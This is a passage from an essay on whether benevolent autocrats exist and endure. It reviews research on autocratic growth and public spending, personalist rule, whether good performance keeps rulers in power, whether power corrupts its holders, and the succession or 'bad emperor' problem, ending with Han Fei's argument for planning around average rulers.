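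Spending on schools and health is somewhat better evidence of motive than growth is. In a smaller group of 182 autocrats, 3.8% were associated with significantly high public spending on education and 9.3% with significantly low spending. The first figure is again close to what chance would produce. Results for health were similar but less certain. A large budget can still go to a ruler's friends, and a benevolent ruler of a bankrupt country may have little to spend.

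### Personal rule and party rule

On the rival view, a good ruler does more good when nobody can block him. If many unchecked rulers were both kind and capable, their countries should grow quickly. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025, revised 2026) separates personalist autocracies from institutionalised ones, where a party, an army or a legislature limits the ruler. Between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. Over 50 years, a gap of one percentage point adds up to a 64% difference in income.

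These averages could reflect other differences between the countries. Blattman and colleagues therefore studied what happened when a country changed its type of regime, and adjusted for its income over the previous four years because economic trouble often comes before such changes. They used eight lists of autocracies and found that autocracy reduced income when they used five of them. Wherever a reduction appeared, it was concentrated in the personalist regimes, and institutionalised autocracies did about as well as democracies.

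Treating personalism as the cause assumes that, after accounting for recent income, nothing else affected both the regime and the economy. A looming civil war could easily affect both. Blattman and colleagues also sort autocracies into two groups, although they accept that a ruler may gather personal power gradually, which makes it uncertain where to draw the line. Comparing two groups doesn't show whether the harm to growth builds up step by step or appears only at the extreme. If it appears only at the extreme, a strong leader may do little damage as long as some checks on him remain.

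Blattman and colleagues link the slower growth to some mixture of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. A greedy ruler could cause all three, but so could a well-meaning one who can't make believable promises to investors or get honest advice about a war.

Singapore is the favourite example of people who believe in benevolent autocrats, but Blattman and colleagues classify it as an institutionalised autocracy because of its ruling party. Thorsen thinks Lee Kuan Yew was clearly in control of the party. Both could be true, because Lee might have dominated the party's decisions while investors trusted the party to keep his promises after he had gone. In that case, the party deserves some of the credit for Singapore's growth.

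### Looking beyond growth

If benevolent rulers were behind the fast growth of some autocracies, those countries should also do unusually well at things that a selfish ruler has less reason to provide. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, tested this for more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. They built an index of what they call long-term benevolence from six indicators in V-Dem, a large database on political systems. Three of them concern public goods:

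- whether social and infrastructure spending benefits the public or only particular groups;
- whether everyone can get a good basic education;
- whether everyone can get good basic health care.

The other three concern how political leaders make important decisions:

- whether they give public reasons for them;
- whether they justify them by the common good;
- whether they acknowledge and respect counterarguments.

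Millemaci and colleagues combined the six indicators using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted average that best captures what several measures have in common. The weights were roughly equal, and the index accounts for about two-thirds of the indicators' variation. As a check, they showed that when a country's score rose, its government tended to spend a larger share of national income on public investment over the following years.

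Democracies scored higher in every decade. After adjusting for geography, religion, legal traditions and population density, the gap was always more than 0.85 standard deviations, and more than one standard deviation in four of the six decades. When a statistical procedure chose which adjustments to make, the smallest gap was 0.74 standard deviations.

Growth rates varied almost twice as much among autocracies as among democracies, with standard deviations of 3.44 and 1.83 percentage points. The two groups showed no comparable difference in the spread of the six indicators. Equality in education and health varied slightly less among autocracies, while the other four indicators varied somewhat more. No group of autocracies had exceptionally high scores on the index, and for any given score, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies exceeded it. Millemaci and colleagues conclude that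 the fast growth of some autocracies probably comes from the self-interest of their regimes.

The scores for 2010–2019 show how little growth and the index have to do with each other.

| Country | Type | Growth per year | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Democracy | 0.42% | 4.46 |
| Bhutan | Democracy | 4.34% | 2.85 |
| Singapore | Autocracy | 3.16% | 2.64 |
| Cambodia | Autocracy | 5.22% | −2.23 |
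| Bangladesh | Autocracy | 5.43% | −2.36 |
| Turkmenistan | Autocracy | 6.29% | −2.67 |

Norway had the highest score of any country. Singapore came twentieth and was the only autocracy in the top 20. Bhutan came fifteenth, but Millemaci and colleagues class it as a democracy for the whole decade because it held its first parliamentary elections in 2008. Its score may still owe something to the kings who ruled before the elections, because good schools and clinics take years to build.

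The index has a serious weakness as a measure of benevolence. It includes respect for counterarguments, which is almost part of the definition of democracy, so an autocrat who cared deeply about his people but disliked debate would score lower. Millemaci and colleagues therefore built a second index from only the three public-goods indicators. Most of their results held, but the narrower index no longer predicted public investment.

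Another difficulty is that the index measures what governments do, and a selfish politician who needs millions of votes may provide excellent schools. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect democracies to score well even if nobody in power cared about anyone else, so the high democratic scores are weak evidence about leaders' motives. The low autocratic scores are better evidence, because an autocrat with money to spare can provide good schools and clinics if he wants to. These low scores suggest that few autocrats have had both the wish and the ability to do so.

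The index also gives each country one score per decade, so a short period of good rule could disappear into the average. Countries with good conditions for kind and capable government may also be more likely to become democracies, which would leave autocrats with the harder places to govern. The gap between democracies and autocracies remained when Millemaci and colleagues excluded high-income countries, but that only partly answers the objection.

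An earlier study by Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu found that life expectancy and primary school enrolment varied more among autocracies than among democracies, as we would expect if some autocrats were unusually benevolent. Millemaci and colleagues reply that such measures, especially life expectancy, change slowly and may reflect the work of earlier governments. The objection is reasonable, but judgements about equality in education and health may also lag behind a government's efforts. The evidence against the existence of a group of outstanding autocracies is therefore good but not conclusive.

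Good intentions could be fairly common among autocrats even though good results are rare. Thorsen found from her obituaries that at least a quarter of dictators had strong ideological motives. Some of those men, like Pol Pot, sincerely believed in terrible ideas. Others may have resembled Nyerere and meant well but governed badly.

The argument's fourth premise is that good intentions can fail because a ruler can't act on them, loses them or dies. Nyerere's failure shows that they can also fail because the ruler's plans are wrong. He had the power to carry out his plans, and he seems to have cared about Tanzanians throughout. Nobody else in the country had the power to stop the collectivisation before it did so much damage.

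## Does governing well keep a ruler in power?

Nyerere's policies ruined Tanzania's economy, but nobody forced him from office, so good results may do little to keep a ruler in power. The opposing view is that people support a government that improves their lives, and that their support keeps it in office. Political scientists use the term *performance legitimacy* for a right to rule based on good results rather than on elections, religion or royal blood.

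About 3,000 years ago, the house of Zhou overthrew China's Shang dynasty. According to South China Morning Post's *Communist Party powered by history?*, the Duke of Zhou justified the overthrow with the Mandate of Heaven, the doctrine that heaven removes bad rulers and gives power to virtuous ones, who keep it only while they behave well. Roy (2022), in *The Mandate of Heaven*, traces performance legitimacy in modern China back to this doctrine.

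The Mandate of Heaven doesn't show that virtue kept Chinese dynasties in power. The Zhou used it to justify a war they had already won, and any later rebel could cite his own victory as proof of heaven's support. It also gave people a reason to turn against a ruler when things went badly, because a famine weakens a claim to the throne based on good harvests but not one based on birth.

### Growth and pensions

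It is hard to test whether growth keeps rulers in power, because a ruler's hold on power can also affect growth. Investors may leave when they expect a ruler to fall, which slows the economy. Burke (2011), in *Economic Growth and Political Survival*, dealt with this by looking at changes in growth that rulers had not caused. He used data on 160 countries from 1963 to 2001 and four outside influences on growth: world prices for a country's exports, growth in the countries that bought them, rainfall and temperature.

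In autocracies, an extra percentage point of growth cut the ruler's chance of losing office in the next year by 1.2 percentage points. Autocracies in the data changed rulers about once a decade, so the yearly risk would fall from about 10% to 8.8%. If the effect held every year, a ruler whose economy grew 3 points faster could expect about 16 years in office instead of 10.

That would be a large reward, but the estimate is imprecise and passes only a weak test of statistical significance. It also measures the effect of growth that comes from luck, such as a rise in the price of copper, which gives a ruler more money for his generals however badly he governs. Burke suspects that growth would protect a ruler more if he had earned it, because his supporters would give him credit for it, but he could not test this. He also found that rulers purged more opponents in years when growth was weak,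 which may help some rulers survive a bad economy.

Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, also found that growth helps dictators stay in office, but that the higher incomes it brings tend to undermine their regimes after they leave. Spain's income per person quadrupled under Franco. His regime stayed brutal until he died in 1975, and Spain became a democracy within a few years.

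Spain was not unusual. Treisman listed 21 dictators under whom income per person passed $6,000 (in 1990 prices). While they ruled, their countries' scores on a 21-point democracy scale fell slightly on average. In the ten years after they left, the scores rose by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 1.1 points for non-democracies in general. Some of these countries had help, as Germany did when foreign armies occupied it after Hitler. But the pattern also appeared when Treisman, following Jones and Olken, looked only at rulers who died of natural causes. In the decade after such a death, countries with an income per person of $10,000 moved about a fifth of the scale further towards democracy than countries with $1,000. In decades when no ruler left, income made no difference.

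Growth can therefore protect a ruler while making it harder for him to hand the regime to a son or a trusted colleague. A benevolent ruler may not mind if he thinks his people would do well in a democracy.

Welfare programmes may also protect the regime. Knutsen and Rasmussen (2017), in *The Autocratic Welfare State*, argue that autocracies are as likely as democracies to introduce old-age pensions, but cover fewer people and direct the money to supporters they depend on. Unlike a bonus for this year's loyalty, a pension gives an officer a reason to want the regime to still exist in 20 years, which partly solves a commitment problem. Review of Democracy's *Authoritarian Welfare States* (2026) cites other research suggesting that single-party regimes are especially likely to expand welfare because they depend on broader coalitions. Pensions aimed at supporters are closer to selective favours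 than to benevolence, since a ruler who cared about old people would start with the poorest.

### Who can punish a recession

Good results protect a ruler only if bad results would endanger him. Nyrup (2020), in *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?*, studied what happened to 180 autocrats after their first severe recession, defined as a fall of more than 3% in income per person in one year. He grouped them by how experienced their ministers were compared with the ruler, and by how strong civil society (such as unions and independent associations) was. He excluded countries that got more than 20% of their output from natural resources.

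| Ministers | Civil society | Rulers still in office two years after the recession |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | Weak | 80% |
| Experienced | Weak | About 50% |
| Inexperienced | Strong | About 50% |
| Experienced | Strong | 38% |

Rulers who face strong ministers and a strong civil society may fall sooner even in good times, so the table alone doesn't show that recessions brought them down. Nyrup compared each ruler with a similar one who had not had a recession. For rulers under some constraint, a recession of more than 3% made no clear difference, but one of more than 6% made them significantly more likely to fall. For those under little constraint, even a 10% recession did not detectably raise the risk. After the milder recessions, these rulers were more likely to stay in power than similar rulers whose economies had not shrunk.

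Nyrup suggests that an unconstrained ruler can use a crisis to starve his opponents or replace capable officials with loyal ones. That may be true of a few rulers, but the evidence is limited. The groups compared were small (62 rulers for the worst recessions), and Nyrup's matching could not account for everything that makes a ruler secure. A different method, which followed each country from year to year, gave results in the same direction, but most were too weak to rule out chance.

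Revenue from oil and minerals can also help a ruler stay in power through an economic crisis. Krishnarajan (2019), in *Economic Crisis, Natural Resources, and Irregular Leader Removal in Autocracies*, found that crises were strongly linked to the forcible removal of autocrats in the late 19th century, but much more weakly after the 1960s, when many governments began to receive large resource revenues.

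Pressure from outside the regime may make rulers spend more on the public. In 2005 protesters in Kyrgyzstan drove out the president in the Tulip Revolution. The country did not become a democracy, but Nyrup found that its new rulers spent more on health and education than he would have expected from similar countries. They may have done so because they had just seen protesters remove a president, though they may also have cared more about their people than he did.

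### Educated rulers and soldiers

Skill at running an economy might even shorten a ruler's time in power. *Political Leader Survival* (Yu and Jong-A-Pin, 2013) starts from selectorate theory, in which good policy can politically hurt a ruler with a small coalition. It adds the assumption that leaders who are good at economics tend to be worse at stopping revolutions, because they spent their youth at university rather than in the army.

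Suppose each member of a small coalition would receive 120 a year under an economist and 100 under a general, and would lose everything in a revolution. If the chance of a successful revolution is 25% under the economist and 5% under the general, each member can expect 90 a year under the economist and 95 under the general, so they choose the general, although he makes the country poorer. Members of a large coalition benefit mainly from public goods, which they would still enjoy after a revolution, so they choose the economist.

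Yu and Jong-A-Pin tested this on leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004, using education as a sign of economic skill and army rank as a sign of military skill. Among dictators with the smallest coalitions, each step up in education, such as from a bachelor's degree to a master's, was associated with a roughly 80% higher risk of losing office. Each step up on a four-level scale of army rank was associated with a risk about 32% lower. For dictators in the middle of the coalition scale, each step up in education was associated with a risk about 27% higher, and army rank had almost no association with risk.

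These are large effects, but education is a doubtful measure of economic skill. Faster growth lowered the same dictators' risk of losing office, which is odd if managing the economy well puts them in danger. The theory also implies that education should matter most where revolution is a threat, yet the estimated effect was no larger in countries with a lot of protest than in those with little. Army rank did fit the theory, since it protected rulers only where protest was common.

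Treisman's results suggest that educated rulers may lose power because they open up the political system, rather than because they are good at economics. In richer autocracies, rulers with college degrees were more likely to allow political reform, and reformers often lose the fairer elections they introduce. In his data, 58% of autocrats in their first year had a degree, but only 36% of those in their thirtieth year.

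### Why reform endangers the reformer

Opening a closed economy threatens the ruler's own officials first. If anyone can import cars, the import licence held by a minister's brother loses its value, and the new car dealers may use their money to support a rival. The political scientist José Kaire studied how rulers deal with this threat in *Compensating Autocratic Elites* (2019) and in a later book, *The Road to Repression*. He found that economic opening often led to more repression. Many economists had expected free markets to make repression harder, because people who no longer depended on the government for jobs and credit would be freer to oppose it.

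His explanation depends on how strong the regime's insiders are. If they could carry out a coup, a ruler who opens the economy has to convince them that their position is safe, which he can do by cracking down on the outsiders who might replace them. Mexico's presidents turned on an opposition they had tolerated for years, to compensate party leaders for accepting reforms. Human rights abuses also rose in Malaysia and Senegal. If the insiders are too weak to threaten the ruler, he can reform without such a crackdown.

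In an interview that Fortune republished in July 2026 as *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire first said that about half of all autocracies had followed this path after opening their economies, and later that most of those that liberalised had. The exact share is therefore unclear. Some of the repression may have had another cause, because governments often open their economies during a financial crisis, when they are also cutting subsidies and facing angry crowds.

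Under Kaire's explanation, a benevolent ruler has to choose between repression and a higher risk of losing power. Suppose a reform would raise the yearly risk of a coup from 5% to 20%, and a crackdown would lower it to 8%. To protect the reform, he would have to imprison some of the people it was supposed to help. If he refuses, he may lose both the reform and his office.

Reform can also make the public harder to satisfy. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville argued that people who had put up with a grievance for years found it unbearable once they thought they could be rid of it. A ruler who frees half of his political prisoners draws attention to the other half, and the supporters of those still held are now less afraid to protest.

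### Gorbachev

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985. Treisman sees him as a delayed result of development under Leonid Brezhnev, when Soviet society became more urban and educated but showed no sign of becoming democratic. Gorbachev wanted to save the system by improving it. He gave factory managers more freedom but left most prices under state control, and shortages grew worse. He also had bad luck of the kind Burke measured, because the price of oil, a vital export, collapsed in 1986.

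When party officials resisted his reforms, Gorbachev looked for support outside the party. He relaxed censorship, and in 1989 he held partly competitive elections in which some senior officials lost. In 1990 the party gave up its legal monopoly on power. These steps weakened his opponents, but they also weakened the party through which he governed, so he was breaking up his old winning coalition before he had built a new one.

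Gorbachev might have built support among voters, but he never faced a nationwide popular vote while he led the Soviet Union. The legislature elected him president in 1990. Boris Yeltsin won a popular vote for the presidency of the Russian republic in June 1991. Two months later, Gorbachev's vice-president, defence minister and security chief, all of whom he had chosen himself, tried to seize power to stop a treaty that would have given the republics more authority. The coup collapsed within days, but Yeltsin had led the resistance and now had more authority than Gorbachev, who resigned on 25 December as the Soviet Union broke up.

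Few of the party's millions of members tried to save it. One possible reason, which *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush 2019) suggests with a model, is that supporters who already benefit from the status quo have a weaker incentive to act. The model also implies that rulers who can suppress all political action will do so, while those with only moderate power to repress may gamble on allowing it. Gorbachev does not fit this prediction easily, because he inherited a powerful security service and chose not to rely on it.

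Gorbachev did not always avoid force. Soviet troops killed civilians in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius. But he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, the year Deng Xiaoping sent the army against protesters in Beijing. Deng's party is still in power, but that doesn't prove repression was the better strategy, because the two countries differed in other ways. Chinese farmers had already gained a lot from economic reform, while Soviet shoppers faced emptier shelves, and several Soviet republics had strong movements for independence. More growth might have kept Gorbachev in power without more force.

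He held power for nearly seven years, about twice as long as the median dictator in Svolik's data, but his reforms left him with too few supporters when his own appointees turned against him.

### When good rule protects a ruler

Governing well protects a ruler best when it helps the people who could remove or defend him. The benefits must arrive while he is still in office, and they must not give rivals their own organisation or income. A vaccination campaign in a country with strong unions and an experienced cabinet might meet all these conditions.

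A ruler can direct selective favours to the people who threaten him most. In an article reposted in Isegoria's *Bruce Bueno de Mesquita explains the economic logic of autocracy*, Bueno de Mesquita reported that rulers with small coalitions who relied on black-market corruption lasted about 25% longer than those who produced high growth. This suggests that a ruler with a small coalition gives up little security by governing badly. It doesn't prove that corruption kept these rulers in power, since a ruler who already feels secure can steal more freely. Repression is more useful as a reserve because it still works when the money runs out, but it makes losing power more dangerous.

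A ruler can also combine the three methods by paying his generals well, jailing their rivals and building clinics, and economic growth makes all of this easier to afford. A benevolent ruler who relied on good policy alone would be at serious risk of losing power unless he faced voters or a strong civil society.

A benevolent ruler gains less security from helping people who can neither help nor hurt him than from any other part of good government. A reputation for kindness might help him if it made officers reluctant to overthrow him, but a selfish ruler has every reason to seek the same reputation. If Nyrup is right, good results also matter least to the survival of rulers whom nobody can constrain, even though their people depend most on their good intentions.

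## Does holding power change the holder?

People who cannot constrain a ruler need his good intentions to last. Many long-serving rulers disappoint the people who welcomed them, and this has three common explanations. Ruthless people may be better at winning power, in which case the ruler was never as good as he seemed. Power may change the people who hold it. Or a ruler may stay the same while his circumstances change, so that he no longer has to govern well to stay in power.

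A ruler who was bad all along should govern badly from the start, unless he needs to hide his character at first. The other two explanations, that power changed him or that his circumstances changed, both predict a gradual decline and are harder to tell apart. If an ageing autocrat suddenly faced the same dangers and the same doubtful supporters as in his first year, he would govern as he did then unless power had changed him. Few rulers face that test, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

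### Who gets to the top

The best-known argument that power goes to the wrong people is the economist Friedrich Hayek's chapter "Why the Worst Get on Top" in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Hayek argued that a dictator who tries to plan a whole society needs a large group of followers who think alike, and that hatred of an enemy unites people more easily than any constructive aim. Once the dictator is in power, his regime has cruel work to do, such as spying on neighbours and deporting families. People with scruples refuse, so willingness to do it becomes a way to get promoted.

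Even a modest advantage at each promotion can make ruthless people much more common at the top than among those who enter politics. Suppose 2% of entrants are ruthless, and that a ruthless person is twice as likely as anyone else to win each promotion. After four promotions, about 25% of those left are ruthless. If a ruthless person is only one and a half times as likely to win each promotion, about 9% are.

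In their 2020 essay *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that people who score high on narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism are more likely than others to gain power. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. One of their proposals is to develop tests that detect these traits even when a candidate tries to hide them.

It is hard to tell from history whether power changes its holder, because dictators such as Stalin weren't given personality tests before they took power. Biographers infer a dictator's character largely from what he did in office. If the evidence that he was a sadist is a massacre he ordered, his sadism can't also be an independent explanation of the massacre.

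Thorsen argues, by contrast, that people who take a difficult path to power are more likely to be believers. She expects former guerrillas to be the most ideological dictators, followed by people from the political opposition. She places army officers in the middle because coups are dangerous, but officers have weapons and training, and about half of all coup attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. She expects the least conviction from monarchs and members of the existing elite, who can take power with little personal sacrifice.

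Thorsen also thinks the route to power changes people. A guerrilla keeps meeting the injustices he is fighting, which strengthens his commitment, while a prince may never see how his subjects live. Politicians who spend many years in government before becoming ruler may lose touch with the people they set out to help. Her example is Tanzania, where she judges Julius Nyerere and John Magufuli to have been the most ideological of five rulers. Unlike the other three, neither had been in politics for very long before taking over. Five rulers are too few to prove much, but the example suggests that politicians could lose some of their commitment before they reach the top.

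Hayek and Thorsen could both be right, because when seeking power is dangerous, the people who pursue it tend to have strong convictions but aren't necessarily kind. Pol Pot, for example, spent years as a guerrilla and sincerely believed in his cause. Someone who survives that life may also have learned to keep secrets and punish disloyalty quickly, which would make him a worse ruler even if he cared about the public.

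### Giving students power

Laboratory experiments can rule out selection because researchers assign power at random. For *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues ran two such experiments with business students at a Swiss university, using real money.

In the first, they made 162 of 478 students leaders and let each leader divide money with their followers. A leader could accept a default split, give up 10 points to help their followers, or take 50 extra points, which cost their followers a total of 60. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some leaders also had a fourth option, taking 150 extra points, which cost their followers 180. The table gives the estimated share of leaders who took extra money at their followers' expense.

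| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions. Beforehand, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do, and about 97% rejected the selfish choice. The leaders knew this result. After five decisions, 72 of the leaders received two more followers, and after ten, those 72 also received the 150-point option. The others kept one follower and three options.

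Most of the leaders who gained power soon broke the rule they had endorsed. Of the leaders who had rejected the selfish choice in the poll, 19% of those who gained power avoided it in the last ten rounds, compared with 47% of those who did not gain power. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 39% for those who gained power, and from 14% to 15% for the others. Practice at leading was therefore not enough to make people more selfish.

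Honesty gave less protection than the researchers had expected. Students who scored high for honesty on a personality questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at first, but gaining power affected them as much as anyone else. This weakens the case for choosing honest rulers and then trusting them.

It is less clear that power changed anyone's character. A student might be too ashamed to take 50 extra points but not ashamed enough to turn down 150. He would behave well until the fourth option offered him 150, then take it because the temptation had grown, even though his character was the same. Having more followers also makes the same theft easier to excuse, because a loss of 60 points can be split among three people instead of falling on one. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest an experiment in which a leader gains followers and options elsewhere while his choices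 towards one original follower stay the same. If he began to treat that follower worse, a change in the leader would be a much better explanation than it is now.

The effect of power also varied between people. Bendahan and colleagues measured testosterone in the students' saliva before the game and found that gaining power increased selfish choices more than twice as much among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. They could not assign testosterone at random, so some related trait may explain the difference.

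A later study by another team looked more directly for a change in personality. Mead (2018) proposed that power makes people, especially those with high testosterone, more narcissistic, particularly in feeling entitled to exploit others. Dolan (2018) reports in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* that the results linked higher testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. That supports the earlier finding, although the study did not exactly repeat the earlier experiment.

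Other research on power has been less reliable. In many experiments, people only remember or imagine having power. In a famous one from 2006, people drew the letter E on their foreheads. Those who had just recalled a time when they had power were more likely to draw it so that it looked correct to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, which seemed to show that power makes people ignore other points of view. Many Labs 3, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, found no such effect. Bendahan and colleagues avoided one weakness of this research by giving the leaders in their study real control over real money.

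Their game resembles unchecked rule in that the followers could do nothing about the leader's decision. But its leaders had not fought for their positions and had nothing to fear from losing them. They earned an average of about $59 in the second experiment, and nobody's life depended on their choices. A real ruler may behave better than these students because he could do much more harm, or worse because he could gain much more. He also has decades to get used to being obeyed. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary, fairly honest people abuse power when they can profit from it, but weak evidence about how 20 years in power would change those people.

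Historians have to rely on the rulers themselves to learn whether power changed them. Thorsen thinks some dictators lose their ideals because politics cuts them off from ordinary life, but few of the obituaries she studied described a ruler who had become notably more selfish.

### Twenty years in office

Rulers seem to get worse results the longer they stay in office, whether or not their characters change. *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009 and estimated that each additional year a ruler stayed in office reduced annual growth by 0.13 percentage points. After 20 years, the loss would be 2.6 points a year, more than the average growth rate in the data (about 1.6%). Inflation also rose with time in office. A stay of 20 to 25 years lowered a country's score for democratic institutions by about one point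 on a scale from −10 to 10.

The effect on growth was smaller when Latin America was included. There was no clear effect on growth in oil producers, whose economies depend heavily on the price of oil, and none in countries with a much longer history as states, such as Egypt and Ethiopia. These exceptions are a problem for the view that power ruins everyone who holds it. Still, a president of Egypt might change as much as a president of Zaire but do less damage because older institutions limit him.

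How long a ruler stays in office also depends on conditions in the country. A place with weak courts and a divided opposition may have both slow growth and a ruler whom nobody can remove. Papaioannou and van Zanden allowed for lasting differences between countries, but an opposition can weaken during a ruler's time in office, which could affect both how long he stays and the economy.

Papaioannou and van Zanden changed their explanation of why growth and inflation get worse the longer a dictator rules between versions of *The dictator effect*. The 2012 draft suggested that long-serving dictators either have less time left to benefit from growth or no longer receive honest information. The published version (2014) kept the point about information and added a change in the dictator's personality, known as the "winner effect". Figures for growth and inflation can't show which explanation is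 right, because all three causes would make them worse over time.

### Decline without a change of character

Circumstances alone could produce such a decline. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, starts with a leader who takes power with whatever supporters she can find. She wants supporters she likes and trusts, but they all tell her what she wants to hear, so she needs years to learn who they really are. She gradually replaces those she finds she distrusts, and the rest grow more confident of keeping their places.

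Suppose a ruler would distrust half of her original supporters if she knew them well, and that each year she identifies and dismisses a fifth of those who remain in that half. A remaining supporter's annual risk of dismissal is then 10% in the first year, about 5% after five years and about 2% after ten. Suppose also that a rival offers each supporter a total of 10,000, and that supporters value each year's pay at 80% of the previous year's. If they expected a 10% risk every year, she would have to pay each of them 2,800 a year to keep them loyal, compared with 2,160 if they expected a 2% risk.

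Supporters who feel secure also have more reason to defend her against a revolt. She therefore has less need to keep the public content, so she spends less and shifts the remaining spending from public goods towards private favours. She wants the same things in her tenth year as in her first, but she can now get them for less money.

Melnick and colleagues tested this using data on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. They compared how time in office and a much larger winning coalition affected experts' ratings of corruption, equal access to public services and freedom of assembly. The table gives the changes in the ratings, measured in standard deviations.

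| | From a leader's first year to her tenth | From a fairly small coalition to a fairly large one |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefits provided | −0.13 | +1.0 |
| Equal access to public services | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Private favours as a share of benefits | +0.1 | −0.25 |
| Freedom of assembly | −0.2 | +1.2 |

The decline appears in democracies as well as autocracies, but it is small. A country would usually gain far more from a larger coalition than from a newer leader. But the first column probably understates the harm that long-serving autocrats do, because Melnick and colleagues held the size of the coalition constant. A ruler who spends ten years weakening his party and his generals reduces the number of people he has to please, and the resulting damage would appear in the second column.

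The averages could also fall without any leader getting worse. If ruthless rulers outlast decent ones, as careful rulers outlast careless ones, long-serving rulers will look corrupted by power only because the decent ones have already left office.

Melnick and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each leader only with herself at other times. Freedom of assembly still declined and torture still increased. The other results were in the same direction but too weak to rule out chance, which isn't surprising when the average leader stays in office only about four years. Data on government spending for health, education and defence gave similarly weak results. There is fairly good evidence that individual leaders become more repressive over time, but less evidence that they stop providing schools and clinics.

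The leaders' characters could still have changed. A ruler made arrogant by power might also ban protests, which would produce the same ratings the model predicts. But the model explains the pattern without assuming a change in character that nobody has measured.

### Old age

Rulers also get older while in office. In *No Country for Old Men* (2022), Richard Jong-A-Pin and Jochen Mierau start from an idea close to Olson's, that a dictator with fewer years to live has less reason to invest in growth he won't be there to tax. They find that growth does tend to slow as dictators age.

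In theory, the age effect offers a way to tell selfish rulers from benevolent ones. A selfish ruler of 80 gains nothing from a railway that will take 15 years to build, while a benevolent one would still want it for the people who will use it. If most autocrats were benevolent, their age should make little difference to how they invest, apart from the effects of failing health or judgement.

Age doesn't seem to explain the decline that Melnick and colleagues found. In an earlier draft of their study, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) accounted for leaders' age and whether they would die of a chronic illness within five years. Neither had a clear effect on public goods, but time in office still did. Older leaders restricted the press slightly less than younger ones who had served equally long. These results don't contradict the finding about ageing dictators, because they cover all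 leaders, including many in democracies who would have left office long before they died.

### Choosing, replacing or limiting rulers

If the problem is that bad people win power, the remedy is to choose better ones. In an autocracy, a few officers or party officials usually choose the ruler, and they may care more about a candidate's loyalty to them than about his kindness to strangers. A test for malevolence would have to be run by someone the winner couldn't later punish. Better selection would still help, since the honest students started out better, but it wouldn't be enough, because they didn't stay that way.

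Shorter terms would help if power changes people, because each ruler would leave before changing much. They would also help if the problem is that supporters grow too secure, since a new leader has to win over a new and nervous coalition. Melnick and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason countries adopt term limits. But a selfish ruler who must leave next year has the short horizon of Olson's roving bandit, and may steal what he can before he goes. A benevolent ruler would have no reason to loot, although he might have to leave useful work unfinished.

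The strongest evidence supports changing a ruler's incentives. In the data from Melnick and colleagues, a larger coalition improved access to public services about four times as much as nine extra years in office worsened it. In the Swiss experiments, leaders with fewer ways to profit from their power abused it less. Such limits are also useful whichever explanation is right. An auditor who can stop a ruler from taking the pension fund protects pensioners whether the ruler was always a thief or became one after years in office.

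The fourth premise is that good intentions do not reliably survive long tenure. The evidence of decline is clearer for rulers' conduct than for their intentions. The public suffers whether or not a ruler's intentions worsen along with his conduct, but one who has kept his ideals might still accept limits late in his career, while one who has lost them probably wouldn't. A ruler may not notice that he has lost his ideals, particularly if everyone around him has reason to flatter him. A benevolent ruler would therefore do better to accept limits in his first years, even though he still trusts his motives then and sees little need for limits.

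## What happens when a good ruler is replaced

Even if a benevolent ruler keeps his ideals for life, someone else will eventually inherit his powers. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama discusses this danger, traditionally known in China as the "bad emperor" problem, in *China's Bad Emperor Problem* (The American Interest, 2012). He accepts that a government with few checks on its power can achieve a great deal under a good leader, because it can make large decisions quickly. But he asks how a country could guarantee that later leaders will be good too.

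His bad emperors include Wu Zetian, who killed much of the Tang dynasty's aristocracy; the Ming dynasty's Wanli emperor, who refused for nearly a decade to leave his palace or sign documents; and, most recently, Mao. But many historians think Wu governed ably, and blame her reputation on the hostile officials who wrote the histories.

After Mao's death, China adopted a power-sharing arrangement that limited presidential terms and barred anyone over 67 from joining the Politburo Standing Committee. In 2012 Fukuyama called it "largely a mirage" because no court could enforce the rules against a powerful leader. Xi later had the presidential term limit abolished. It was in the constitution, but as Fukuyama pointed out in *China's 'bad emperor' returns*, the party's leaders write the constitution, so it doesn't constrain them.

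### Planning for average rulers

The Chinese philosopher Han Fei, who died in 233 BCE, thought a state shouldn't depend on having a good ruler. His opponents preferred to wait for a wise king, and warned that a tyrant could misuse the strong royal authority Han Fei recommended. In a passage translated in *Submerged by Absolute Power* (Pines 2013), Han Fei answers that great sages and great tyrants each appear once in a thousand generations, and that almost all kings fall in between. He concludes that a state whose laws allow an average king to keep order will fall into disorder only once in a thousand generations, while a state that needs a sage will be well governed only that often.

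In Han Fei's system, an official proposes a task, and the ruler rewards or punishes him depending on whether the result matches the proposal. The ruler alone controls rewards and punishments, but he hides his likes and dislikes and stays out of daily business. Pines thinks Han Fei wanted to stop the ruler's own flaws from damaging the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* cites A. C. Graham's conclusion that an elementary computer could do this ruler's job.

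The ruler would still have to learn about the results from his officials, whom Han Fei regarded as potential murderers. And nobody could make the ruler follow the laws.

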